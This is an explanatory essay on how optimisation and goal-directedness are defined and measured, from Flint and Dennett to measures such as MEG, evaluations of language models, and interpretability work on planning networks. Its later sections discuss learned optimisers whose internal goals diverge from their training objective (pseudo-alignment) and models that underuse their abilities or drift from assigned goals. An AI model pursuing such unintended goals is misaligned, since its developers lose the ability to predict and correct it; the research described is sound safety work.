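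### Systems that come back

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances. The system includes everything involved, so a building site and its builders count as one system. If someone removes a wall at night, for example, the builders replace it the next day.

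Flint's main example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It minimises (*x*² − 2)², whose slope is 4*x*(*x*² − 2), by repeatedly subtracting a thousandth of the slope from its current estimate. If it starts at 1, the slope is −4 and the next estimate is 1.004. After about 1,300 steps it stops at 1.41421356. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and later estimates fall to 1.41421356. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if a central variable were changed partway through.

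Flint describes the basin as every number the variable can hold, which is too broad. If someone overwrites the estimate with −1, the program converges to the negative root, −1.41421356. From 0, it stops immediately and returns 0, because the slope there is zero. From 30, the corrections overshoot like those of the badly tuned torpedo, and the estimates grow without limit. The definition still holds, since Flint says every basin has an edge.

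The bottle cap fails Flint's test because water outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. A ball in a valley passes, but only weakly. With a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can overcome more kinds of disturbance, so Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree.

| System | What it overcomes | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| A capped bottle of water | Nothing | Water outside the bottle |
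| A ball in a valley | A push up the slope | A barrier across the slope |
| A ball in a valley with a robot | A barrier across the slope | One changed bit in critical code |
| A room with a thermostat | An open window | A candle under the sensor |
| The square-root program | A new estimate between 0 and 15 | A damaged line of code |
| A tree | The loss of a branch, or even of the trunk | A long drought |

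Flint also asks whether one can separate the part that optimises from the part it works on. The robot and the ball are easy to tell apart, but a tree can't be divided this way. For the same reason, Flint thinks the question about the liver has no answer. A person earning money and the economy around them together form an optimising system, and the liver is one of many parts the system needs. Filan replied that a liver clearly does optimise some things, such as the stability of conditions in the body, and that he had only denied that it optimises income.

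A third property is how easily one can give the system a new target. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory could make it push the ball uphill, whereas a tree would need new genes in all its cells to grow leaves of a different shape. Being easy to retarget comes closer to what people mean by having a goal, but systems that don't search can also have this property, since anyone can retarget a thermostat by turning its dial.

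### Objections to Flint's definition

In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states towards which a system moves from surrounding states. For example, the temperature of a metal bar evens out from almost any starting point, but few people would call the bar an optimiser. *Defining optimization* counts attractors as optimisation and treats agents as the more interesting cases. A review published with Flint's essay argues that this leaves out learning, which lets an agent reach its goal in many different environments without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The reviewer adds that people who worry about optimisation in general will have to treat pandemics and runaway global warming as the same sort of danger as AI.

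The basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different states of a closed system can never become the same state, and its total entropy, a measure of disorder, doesn't fall. This is a problem for Flint's idea, because it means that no closed system can strictly shrink a large set of states to a small one. Flint suggested assuming an outside source of power or considering only a limited period. Daniel C, in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, explains that only part of a system can become more orderly, and gives three ways this can happen. The optimiser can release waste heat, store a record of the disorder in its own memory, or use information it already has about the thing it is arranging. When the square-root program replaces an old estimate, for instance, the computer warms the air a little. This saves Flint's idea, but somebody has to specify which part of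 the world is supposed to become more orderly.

The choice of description also affects the answer. Suppose a programmer adds 20 useless bits to a program and has it reset them to zero at every step. The set of possible starting states is now about a million times larger and the target is no larger, so the program looks like a much stronger optimiser. One could require the simplest adequate description, but two observers may disagree about which is simplest. *Defining optimization* says there is still no accepted formal definition of optimisation.

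Some programs find the best answer without approaching it gradually. To minimise (*x* − 3)², a program can work out that the slope is 2(*x* − 3), set this to zero and return 3. It has no running estimate to disturb, so it seems to fail Flint's test, although it solves the same kind of problem as the square-root program. The best reply is that finding an answer is different from bringing about a state of affairs. A chess program that only prints the best move doesn't steer a game until someone plays the move. But if that is right, Flint's definition covers steering and leaves out some of what people call optimisation.

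### Inner workings or robust behaviour

Filan believes that whether a system is an optimiser depends on how it works inside. He wanted a definition that people could apply to a program's source code without running it, because one reason to look for optimisers is to decide whether a program is safe to run. Gradient ascent would qualify as an optimiser, since anyone who reads the code can see that each step improves the result a little. He was particularly concerned that a trained network might be a learned optimiser whose target had matched its reward only during training. When he later reviewed his examples, he knew of no definition that met this need.

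The opposing view is that robust behaviour is enough for a system to count as pursuing an objective. One reader of Filan's examples imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, determined to stay on its bottle. It would stay on in a far wider range of circumstances than an ordinary cap, and an observer could discover this without looking inside it. Dennett's intentional stance, which ascribes goals to a system when that helps to predict its behaviour, is similar in spirit.

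Okasha sides with the internal view, mainly because the same behaviour fits many different goals. People also clearly have goals even though their behaviour isn't always robust, since they sometimes give up or change their minds. He thinks the most promising common feature is an inner state that represents the end and helps to produce the behaviour. Whether a tadpole growing into a frog has such a state is less clear. He concludes that if no such feature unites the cases, they don't form a natural category, and people may simply be projecting goals onto them. The internal view also needs an account of representation, since even the position of a thermostat's dial stands for a temperature in some sense.

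Filan's view is more useful for predicting what a system will do in untested situations. Two chess programs could always play the same moves, one by searching and the other by looking up each position in an enormous table of best moves. Their behaviour would be equally robust. But if the rules changed so that the player who gets checkmated wins, a programmer could adapt the searching program by changing its definition of winning, while the table would still list moves for the old game.

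## How goal-directedness can be measured

Any measure that depends only on behaviour must give the same score to a chess program that searches for its moves and to one that looks up the same moves. The best-known formal measures start from Dennett's intentional stance and depend only on behaviour.

### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one traces what happens in its circuits. From the design stance, one works through its program, assuming that nothing breaks down. Both methods would take far too long with a good chess computer. From the intentional stance, one supposes that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, then works out its best move. This prediction may be wrong, but it is the only one an opponent has time to make. People predict animals in the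 same way, expecting a mouse that sees a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another to go to the cheese.

Dennett at first set aside the question of whether the computer really has beliefs and desires. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

Realists about the mind think this is backwards. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, according to a hostile review by Dennett (1988), held that beliefs and desires are real inner states that have definite contents and cause behaviour. If Fodor is right, two systems could behave identically even though only one had a goal. In *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, Stich notes that Dennett came to regret calling his own view "instrumentalism" and considered himself a milder sort of realist. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett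 compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract but useful for describing real forces. Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, objected that such "patterns" are too weak to support the ordinary conviction that beliefs are real, and that Dennett avoided explaining how they relate to the physical levels below.

Dennett's best argument concerns Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers without thinking about what the broker wants. They would still miss a pattern that exists whether or not they notice it. The broker could have ordered the same 500 shares with countless other movements, and the market would have gone on in the same way. The argument doesn't refute Fodor, but it turns the question of whether something has a goal into one about how well a description predicts its behavior, which can be calculated.

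### Why every behaviour fits some goal

Dennett also saw how easily the strategy could become empty. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, which is exactly what the lectern does.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For any system, whether a person, a stone or a broken clock, one can write a utility function that gives 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to everything else. The system maximises this function perfectly. It therefore means nothing to say that a system maximises *some* utility function, a difficulty called the triviality problem.

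Dennett answered that the story about the lectern predicts nothing we didn't already know, since we chose the belief and the desire to fit. Yudkowsky's rule of counting the information needed to state a preference works the same way. A goal made to fit a mouse's exact path through a maze takes as long to state as a list of its turns, but "it goes to the cheese" is short and may predict every turn. A measure must therefore penalise complicated goals or limit the goals it considers. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) uses a similar idea to defend a stronger realism than Dennett's, in which a physical system properly contains a pattern when a short program can interpret the system as having that pattern.

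### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. A "device" description says directly what the system does in response to each input. An "agent" description gives a function that the system optimises and leaves its actions to be worked out. If both kinds of description are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

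P(agent | behaviour) = *M*(agent) / [*M*(agent) + *M*(device)]

where each *M* is the probability that descriptions of that kind, averaged together, assign to the observed behaviour.

The test used a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move from two facts, its last move and what is in front of it. There are 24 combinations, so even without randomness there are about 10¹⁴ possible devices. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and usually makes a move that is best for getting there. The table shows −ln *M* for five paths. Lower numbers mean a better fit, and a difference of *d* means odds of e^*d* to 1.

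| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct route to the balloon favours the agent explanation over the device explanation by about 940 to 1. The clumsy route favours it by nearly 100,000 to 1, because the balloon is hard to reach and a device would be unlikely to get there by simple reactions.

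The comparison only ranks the descriptions it includes. For the random path, it gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device. But giving each of the four moves equal probability would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either description's score (lower is better). The wall-following path might look like that of an agent that wants to avoid walls, but that was not one of the four goals included. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned to a different one. The device description scored 64.5 and an agent with one fixed goal scored 92.1, but an agent that could occasionally change its goal scored 30.3.

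Each description also needs a starting probability, and Orseau and colleagues discuss a general version in which shorter programs get a higher one. But a program can work out the best action for a goal, so anyone can turn an agent into a device by adding that program, which lengthens the description by a fixed amount. If slower programs also get a lower probability, device descriptions are penalized for time spent planning while agent descriptions are not, and everything may start to look like an agent. Agent descriptions then need an extra penalty. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's prior knowledge and limits, and they call their definition of agency relative.

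In their informal examples, a thrown stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since its rule and its goal are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that plays well even without searching ahead. One can describe that network with a huge list of weights or just by saying that it wants to win, so it counts as an agent. By the same reasoning, the chess program that looks up every move in an enormous table would also count as an agent.

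### How well a goal predicts choices

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), instead of a choice between two categories. By this measure, the better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it is optimising a utility function, the more goal-directed it is towards that function.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes one way or the other. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. To predict the mouse, one needs to know what a cheese-seeking mouse would do, but such a mouse might be more or less competent. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the mouse could have, and for each level take the most random behaviour that achieves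 it. Choosing the most random behaviour (the one with maximum entropy) avoids adding assumptions that the goal doesn't justify. In this example, the predicted probability that the mouse goes towards the cheese is

*p* = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β measures how strongly utility governs the choice. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always gets the cheese. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting prediction gives to the mouse's actual choices, minus the same average for a coin toss:

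MEG = max over β of the average of [ln *p*(actual choice) − ln ½]

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best fit is *p* = 0.8, which requires β = ln 2. The average logarithm is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a coin toss it is ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its average is 0 and its score is 0.69. With more than one decision, the terms are added up, and with *n* options the comparison is with ln(1/*n*).

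MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score has three properties one would want.

- **Units don't matter.** Multiplying all the utilities by a number other than zero, or adding a constant to them, leaves the score unchanged. If one simply fixed β at 1, doubling the value of cheese would make the same perfect mouse look more goal-directed.
- **The score has limits.** It is 0 for completely random choices and can't exceed the sum of ln *n* over all the decisions. Ten choices between two options allow at most 6.9. The score is therefore better understood as an amount of evidence than as a percentage.
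- **Influence is necessary.** A system scores 0 for any utility function that its decisions can't affect.

The lectern and Filan's bottle cap also score 0 if they can only stay put, because ln 1 = 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The formula allows β to be negative, and a large negative β predicts this mouse perfectly. The first property implies the same result, since multiplying the utilities by −1 turns a preference for cheese into an aversion. Similarly, a student who gets every answer wrong in a long true-or-false test must know the material, because nobody does that badly by accident. To separate seeking from avoiding, MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving the score a minus sign whenever the system does worse than random behaviour.

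When the goal is unknown, one can look for the utility function that gives the highest score. The triviality problem then returns unless one limits what the function may depend on. If it may depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three candidates: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it and not caring. But when the function may depend on the system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score. Scoring a language model for goals about the text it writes would therefore reveal little.

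The search can also find a narrower goal than the one that produced the behaviour. In a windy grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best behaviour for reaching any square in a target area, then made the area larger. The score for the true goal fell, because a larger area is easier to reach by accident. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the behaviour always led to the nearest target squares and so looked like a strong preference for those squares. It can also be hard to separate means from ends. If an agent affects next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it will score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for its goal about next week.

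### Whether the measure depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their objections is that MEG doesn't distinguish between having a goal and being able to achieve it. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse that wants cheese behaves the same as one that is wandering about, and both score 0. Something that wanted cheese but couldn't move would also score 0. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that a score of 0 means there is no evidence of a goal, not that there is no goal.

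The difficulty also arises in less extreme cases. A mouse might want the cheese but have such a poor sense of smell that it finds the cheese only 55 per cent of the time. Comparing its choices with where the cheese is gives a score of just 0.005. If the mouse always follows the smell, comparing its choices with what it smells gives 0.69, because it is doing the best it can with the information it has. This second comparison solves the problem, but it requires already knowing what the mouse can smell.

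Another objection is that behaviour may not show exactly what a goal is. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. One can always add another condition to the goal, and the behaviour observed so far may fit both versions. Experiments can rule out some of the candidates by swapping the cheese for a different piece or feeding the mouse first, because different goals would then lead to different behaviour. Dickinson's experiments with rats used this method. But someone has to think of the alternatives first, and no series of experiments can exclude all of them. Dennett accepts that two interpretations may sometimes be equally good, with no further fact to decide between them. This is more acceptable in philosophy than in a safety test, because two goals that fit every test so far may lead to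 different actions in a new situation.

Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the grid. If the two compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. When one mouse sees its rival walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MacDermott and colleagues' diagrams describe a single agent in an environment that doesn't react strategically. Methods from game theory can handle several agents, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An experimenter can sometimes avoid this by replacing the second mouse with a robot whose behaviour is fixed and known. That doesn't work for a market or a group of AI systems that adapt to one another. The objection seems right in those cases, although goals may still exist even when they are hard to calculate.

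Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't help either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, though they acknowledge that their choice of classifier may explain the failure. They concluded that networks don't encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But a network that sorts points isn't pursuing anything, so the experiment provides little evidence about goals.

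Their conclusion is partly right, because no single number can measure how goal-directed a system is regardless of which goals, variables and alternatives one considers. But speed also depends on what one measures it against, and that doesn't make it a matter of opinion. Dennett similarly says of his own strategy that people are free to adopt it or not, but whether it succeeds is "perfectly objective". Two observers who agree on the variables and the list of goals will calculate the same score for the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard do not object to using such measures as practical tools, provided researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

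### Separating ability from effort in language models

If an AI system does badly at a task, it may be unable to do better, or it may not be using all its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a test to distinguish the two. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

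The researchers estimated what a model could achieve by testing it separately on each part of a task and combining the results in simulations. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, a model's skill at measuring blocks predicts a tower of 17 cm, and the model actually builds one of 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random divided by the predicted gain, which is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this approach could in theory handle their example of a stone that craves cheese.

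The tasks took place in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent, so a good estimate required several. In one task the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. In another it was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. A third task also required it to build those towers, while a fifth of its actions failed at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of these. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

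Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build specified towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out which towers to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score reflects a fairly stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement did not bring it close to its full ability.

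A low score doesn't necessarily mean a lack of effort. A model may fail to identify the need to combine its abilities, although, judging by the logs, the models nearly always had the right approach. Training may also have given a model a tendency to finish quickly, which competes with the goal in the prompt. The test measures only how well a model pursues the goal it has been given, so it can't detect a goal that nobody gave the model.

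The tasks also soon became too easy. *GDM paper*, a comment on the work, notes that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 already scored over 95 per cent, so the tasks cannot show whether later models are more goal-directed. It adds that the method works only for tasks that divide neatly into parts.

Other tests measure whether a model keeps to its goal over time. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) gave models a goal and then exposed them to pressures towards competing ones. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, but all the models drifted to some extent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a graded test by Chiappetta and Mahari that also treats a stable goal as the mark of purpose. At level 0 a system only reacts, at level 1 it can restate a goal but is easily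 diverted, and at level 2 it keeps the goal within a single context or over a short period.

### Comparing behaviour with an internal map

A model that takes a wrong turn may be pursuing its goal with a mistaken picture of its surroundings, like the robot that Wei Dai imagined. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such a picture inside GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights are public. They gave the model the whole grid as text and had it move step by step to a goal square, in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15.

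The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in those with more walls. Mirroring or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key about two-thirds of the time. The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. Someone who watched only these runs might conclude that the model had a second goal of collecting keys, when it may just have been following that association.

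To read the model's internal picture of the grid, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts what is in a given square from some of the model's internal activity. It identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It usually placed the goal in the right area but was imprecise about the exact square, and it often missed walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the map formed by the probe's predictions. On average, 58 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on this map.

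This suggests that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than weak pursuit of the goal, but the evidence is not strong. Often two of the four moves are correct on a map, so some moves will match it by chance. The real grid also fit the model's moves better than the decoded map did, with about 87 per cent correct compared with 82.5 per cent. The map did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but that also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

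A second probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves at once. Just before the model answered, the probe got the next move right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the model began to reason, the probe got the next move right only 41.5 per cent of the time, but it predicted longer sequences better than it did just before the answer. At that earlier stage, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. So the model's activity contained some information about a route before the model had written anything.

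A probe can find information that the model never uses. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening on systems to tell apparent goals from mechanisms that store a goal and keep it stable. Arghal and colleagues made a preliminary attempt at this by replacing the model's internal activity with its activity on a grid where the goal or the model's position was different. The model's choices changed only when they did this in all layers at once, and only at the part of the text that described the grid or just before the answer. The first is close to giving the model a different grid to read, and the second is close to replacing its answer. When they changed a single layer at the points in the text where the probe had found the map, the model's choices did not change. Nanda and colleagues tested their network's five frequencies by removing them, but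 nobody has yet shown that this model uses the map the probe can read to make its choices.

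## Whether training produces planning and goals that nobody specified

The language model that collected useless keys in small grids may only have been following an association from its training text. But Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that training could also give a network real goals that its developers never chose.

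Gradient descent searches for weights that score well. A network trained this way is a learned optimiser if it runs its own search among possible actions or plans and ranks them by a criterion it contains. An ordinary image classifier is not a learned optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything. Hubinger and his co-authors coined the name "mesa-optimiser" for a learned optimiser, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Hubinger described the idea as optimisation "one level below" where people expect it.

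The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training selects networks for how well they perform, not for how they do it.
2. On varied tasks, a compact internal search may perform better than any set of fixed rules that training could find.
3. The criterion that guides this search has to match the training objective only on the training data.
4. Training may therefore produce a network that competently pursues some other outcome when its situation changes.

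Gradient descent selects for performance almost by definition. Developers may also penalise large weights, and networks tend to settle on simple functions, but neither influence favours a particular goal. More importantly, though, gradient descent moves in small steps, each of which has to improve performance. Part of a search procedure may be useless on its own, so training might never produce a complete one. Similarly, populations in Avida never evolved the operation EQU when Lenski and colleagues rewarded no simpler operations.

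### Why an internal search might pay

Hubinger and colleagues supported the claim about varied tasks with a simple model. Suppose that a network faces *N* different situations, each of which needs a different response. Training has *P* bits of optimisation to spend, where each bit halves the remaining options. It can spend them on tuning the responses, which divides them among the *N* situations. Or it can spend *f*(*x*) of them on building a search that contributes *x* bits in every situation. The total for each situation is

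(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

For example, let *P* be 1,000, and let a search that contributes 10 bits cost 500 to build.

| Number of situations | Bits per situation, tuning only | Bits per situation, with search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.5 |

So search does better than fixed rules when there are many situations. They admit that the model makes questionable assumptions, and the most important seems to be that nothing learned in one situation helps in another. A rule about keeping the king safe helps in millions of chess positions, and training has to produce it only once. The model therefore underestimates fixed rules. The small network that learned clock arithmetic also solved sums it had never seen, using a compact method that involved no search.

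A search can also be shorter to describe than the behaviour it produces. A list of the turns through one long maze is longer than a program that finds a path through any maze. If training favours short descriptions, it might produce a general maze-solver even though it used only one maze.

Other pressures work against search. Most networks have a fixed number of layers and so a fixed number of steps in which to search, and any penalty on running time favours working out good rules in advance. Developers can also write the search themselves, as they do for chess engines, so a network gains less from learning its own. We can't tell from theory alone which pressures are stronger, but Hubinger and colleagues made a testable prediction that a network trained to play chess well with no search program attached would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, which tries out sequences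 of moves and replies.

### Why its criterion might differ from the objective

A network trained to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door is red could learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and either would earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, only the network that seeks doors would still go to the door. Hubinger and colleagues call a network pseudo-aligned if its criterion agrees with the objective on past data but not in general.

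They also gave reasons to expect training to produce the wrong criterion. There are more wrong criteria than right ones, and some of the wrong ones are simpler or quicker to apply. For example, caring about pain directly is much easier for a child than caring only about spreading its genes, which would require it to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

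The number of wrong criteria is weak evidence by itself that training will produce one, because training doesn't choose among criteria at random. An enormous number of wrong rules fit the sums that the clock network trained on, yet it learned the right one. A better argument is that training favours simpler criteria, but that leads to the wrong criterion only when the wrong one is simpler. A red thing may be easier to recognise than a door, but we can't predict how often such shortcuts exist.

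### The analogy with evolution

Natural selection favoured ancestors who reproduced more, yet it produced people who can plan and who often choose not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues used this example to illustrate their whole argument, with selection as the training process and human brains as the learned optimisers. They did not expect the comparison to hold up under close scrutiny and called it an "evocative analogy", but they also considered it, to some extent, a proof that such a thing can happen.

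Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that the analogy between evolution and training is misleading. Evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, by selecting genes that build a brain with reward circuits and a capacity to learn. The brain then acquires its values from a lifetime of experience. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the network's own weights at every step. Pope therefore thinks that training resembles a person's development from birth to adulthood rather than the evolution of the species.

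He also questioned the usual explanation based on changed surroundings. People who love ice cream today grew up with it, unlike Stone Age people, and their reward circuits responded every time they ate it. If developers rewarded a network for eating ice cream and it learned to seek ice cream, nobody would call that a surprising failure.

Hubinger and colleagues had already noted part of this difference: evolution can specify the brain only through DNA, whereas deep learning selects each weight individually. Pope's objection seems right about probabilities, since the gap between reproduction and human aims can't be used to estimate how far a trained network's aims would stray from its objective. His own comparison is not entirely reassuring, though, because people who grow up with similar rewards can want very different things. The analogy still shows that a process can rank its products by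 one outcome and produce planners who pursue another.

### A network that plans how to push boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner may make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues designed a network that plays it well. Its three layers run three times before every move, and each layer contains 32 "channels", maps of the board with one value for each square. The network learns from rewards alone and has no separate module that predicts the results of moves or compares plans.

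The network played as if it planned, but rules of thumb might produce the same moves. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore set three conditions for planning. The network must form plans, it must evaluate them by their predicted consequences, and the plans must influence its actions.

The researchers trained simple probes to predict whether a box would later leave a square, and in which direction, from the network's activity at that square. When the predictions were drawn on the board as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five steps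 before moving, the plans that the probes found became more accurate.

To test whether the plans affected the network's behaviour, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player to walk, and 200 more with a short and a long route for pushing one box. They then added patterns to the network's activity that marked the short route as unused and pointed to the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the player took the long route and solved the level 90 to 99 per cent of the time, and the box took the long route 56 to 81 per cent of the time. Random patterns of similar size worked about 30 per cent of the time for the player and 4 to 32 per cent for the box.

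Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then explained how the weights of a network of the same design build these plans. They found that 59 of its 96 channels store paths. A high value in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will later move right. Planning works like this:

1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets and mark the first squares of possible paths.
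2. Others extend each path by one square at a time, more strongly in a straight line than around a corner.
3. A path that runs into a wall gets a negative value there, which spreads back along the path and erases it, so that another route can grow.
4. If two routes for the same box compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The researchers disabled channels by clearing the information those channels had stored from earlier steps. Disabling the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while disabling the 37 others cut it by 10.5 per cent. Part of that difference could have come from disabling more channels, so they also disabled 37 path channels chosen at random, which cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent. They then rewrote the stored paths to make the network choose a different move. Editing the channels for box and player movements together worked in 88.1 per cent of cases.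 Editing only the player-movement channels worked in 53.2 per cent, because those channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. In one level, when they replaced the negative values at a wall with positive ones, the network planned a route straight through it.

People specified a great deal here, including 900,000 practice levels and a reward of 10 points for solving a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for each step. They also chose an architecture that repeatedly applies the same weights to every square, which is well suited to extending a path one square at a time. But nobody specified that the network should extend paths or erase bad ones. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a more conventional network too, but they left open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in any environment.

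Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that learned optimisers which pursue goals now exist, and that this network's criterion differs from its reward. The network loses points for every step, yet the values along a path don't reflect the path's length. It normally takes short routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target. To separate a route's length from how soon it connects, the researchers planted two unfinished routes in the network's memory, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one. This is a harmless case of what the 2019 argument predicted. A sceptic could reply that Hubinger and colleagues required an objective that the network represents explicitly, whereas here the preference for short routes exists only in the timing. It is hard to deny that the network searches, but its goal, if "goal" is the right word, is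 limited to boxes and targets.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The prediction about chess has held up fairly well. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network passes a position through its 15 layers once and gives a probability for each legal move, yet it reaches a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess.

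The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, because look-ahead was most likely to be visible in them. In one, White gives up a knight, Black captures it, and White checkmates with a rook. They ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied its activity for a single square into its run on the original. Changing the square where the rook would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move, although the rook's move was still two turns away. Across the puzzles, replacing the activity on the square where the later move would land made the correct first move less likely, by the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. A probe of the network's activity also identified that square 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

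This was evidence of looking ahead along one line of play, whereas a search compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network compares lines, since disrupting the squares that mattered to one often made it choose another. Cruz also found traces of future moves up to the seventh, counting both sides' turns, though the evidence for the seventh was weak.

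Leela's look-ahead is less surprising than the Sokoban network's because, according to Jenner and colleagues, this version of Leela learned to reproduce the results of tree searches that an earlier model had carried out. Nobody programmed it to look ahead, but looking ahead is a good way to reproduce those results.

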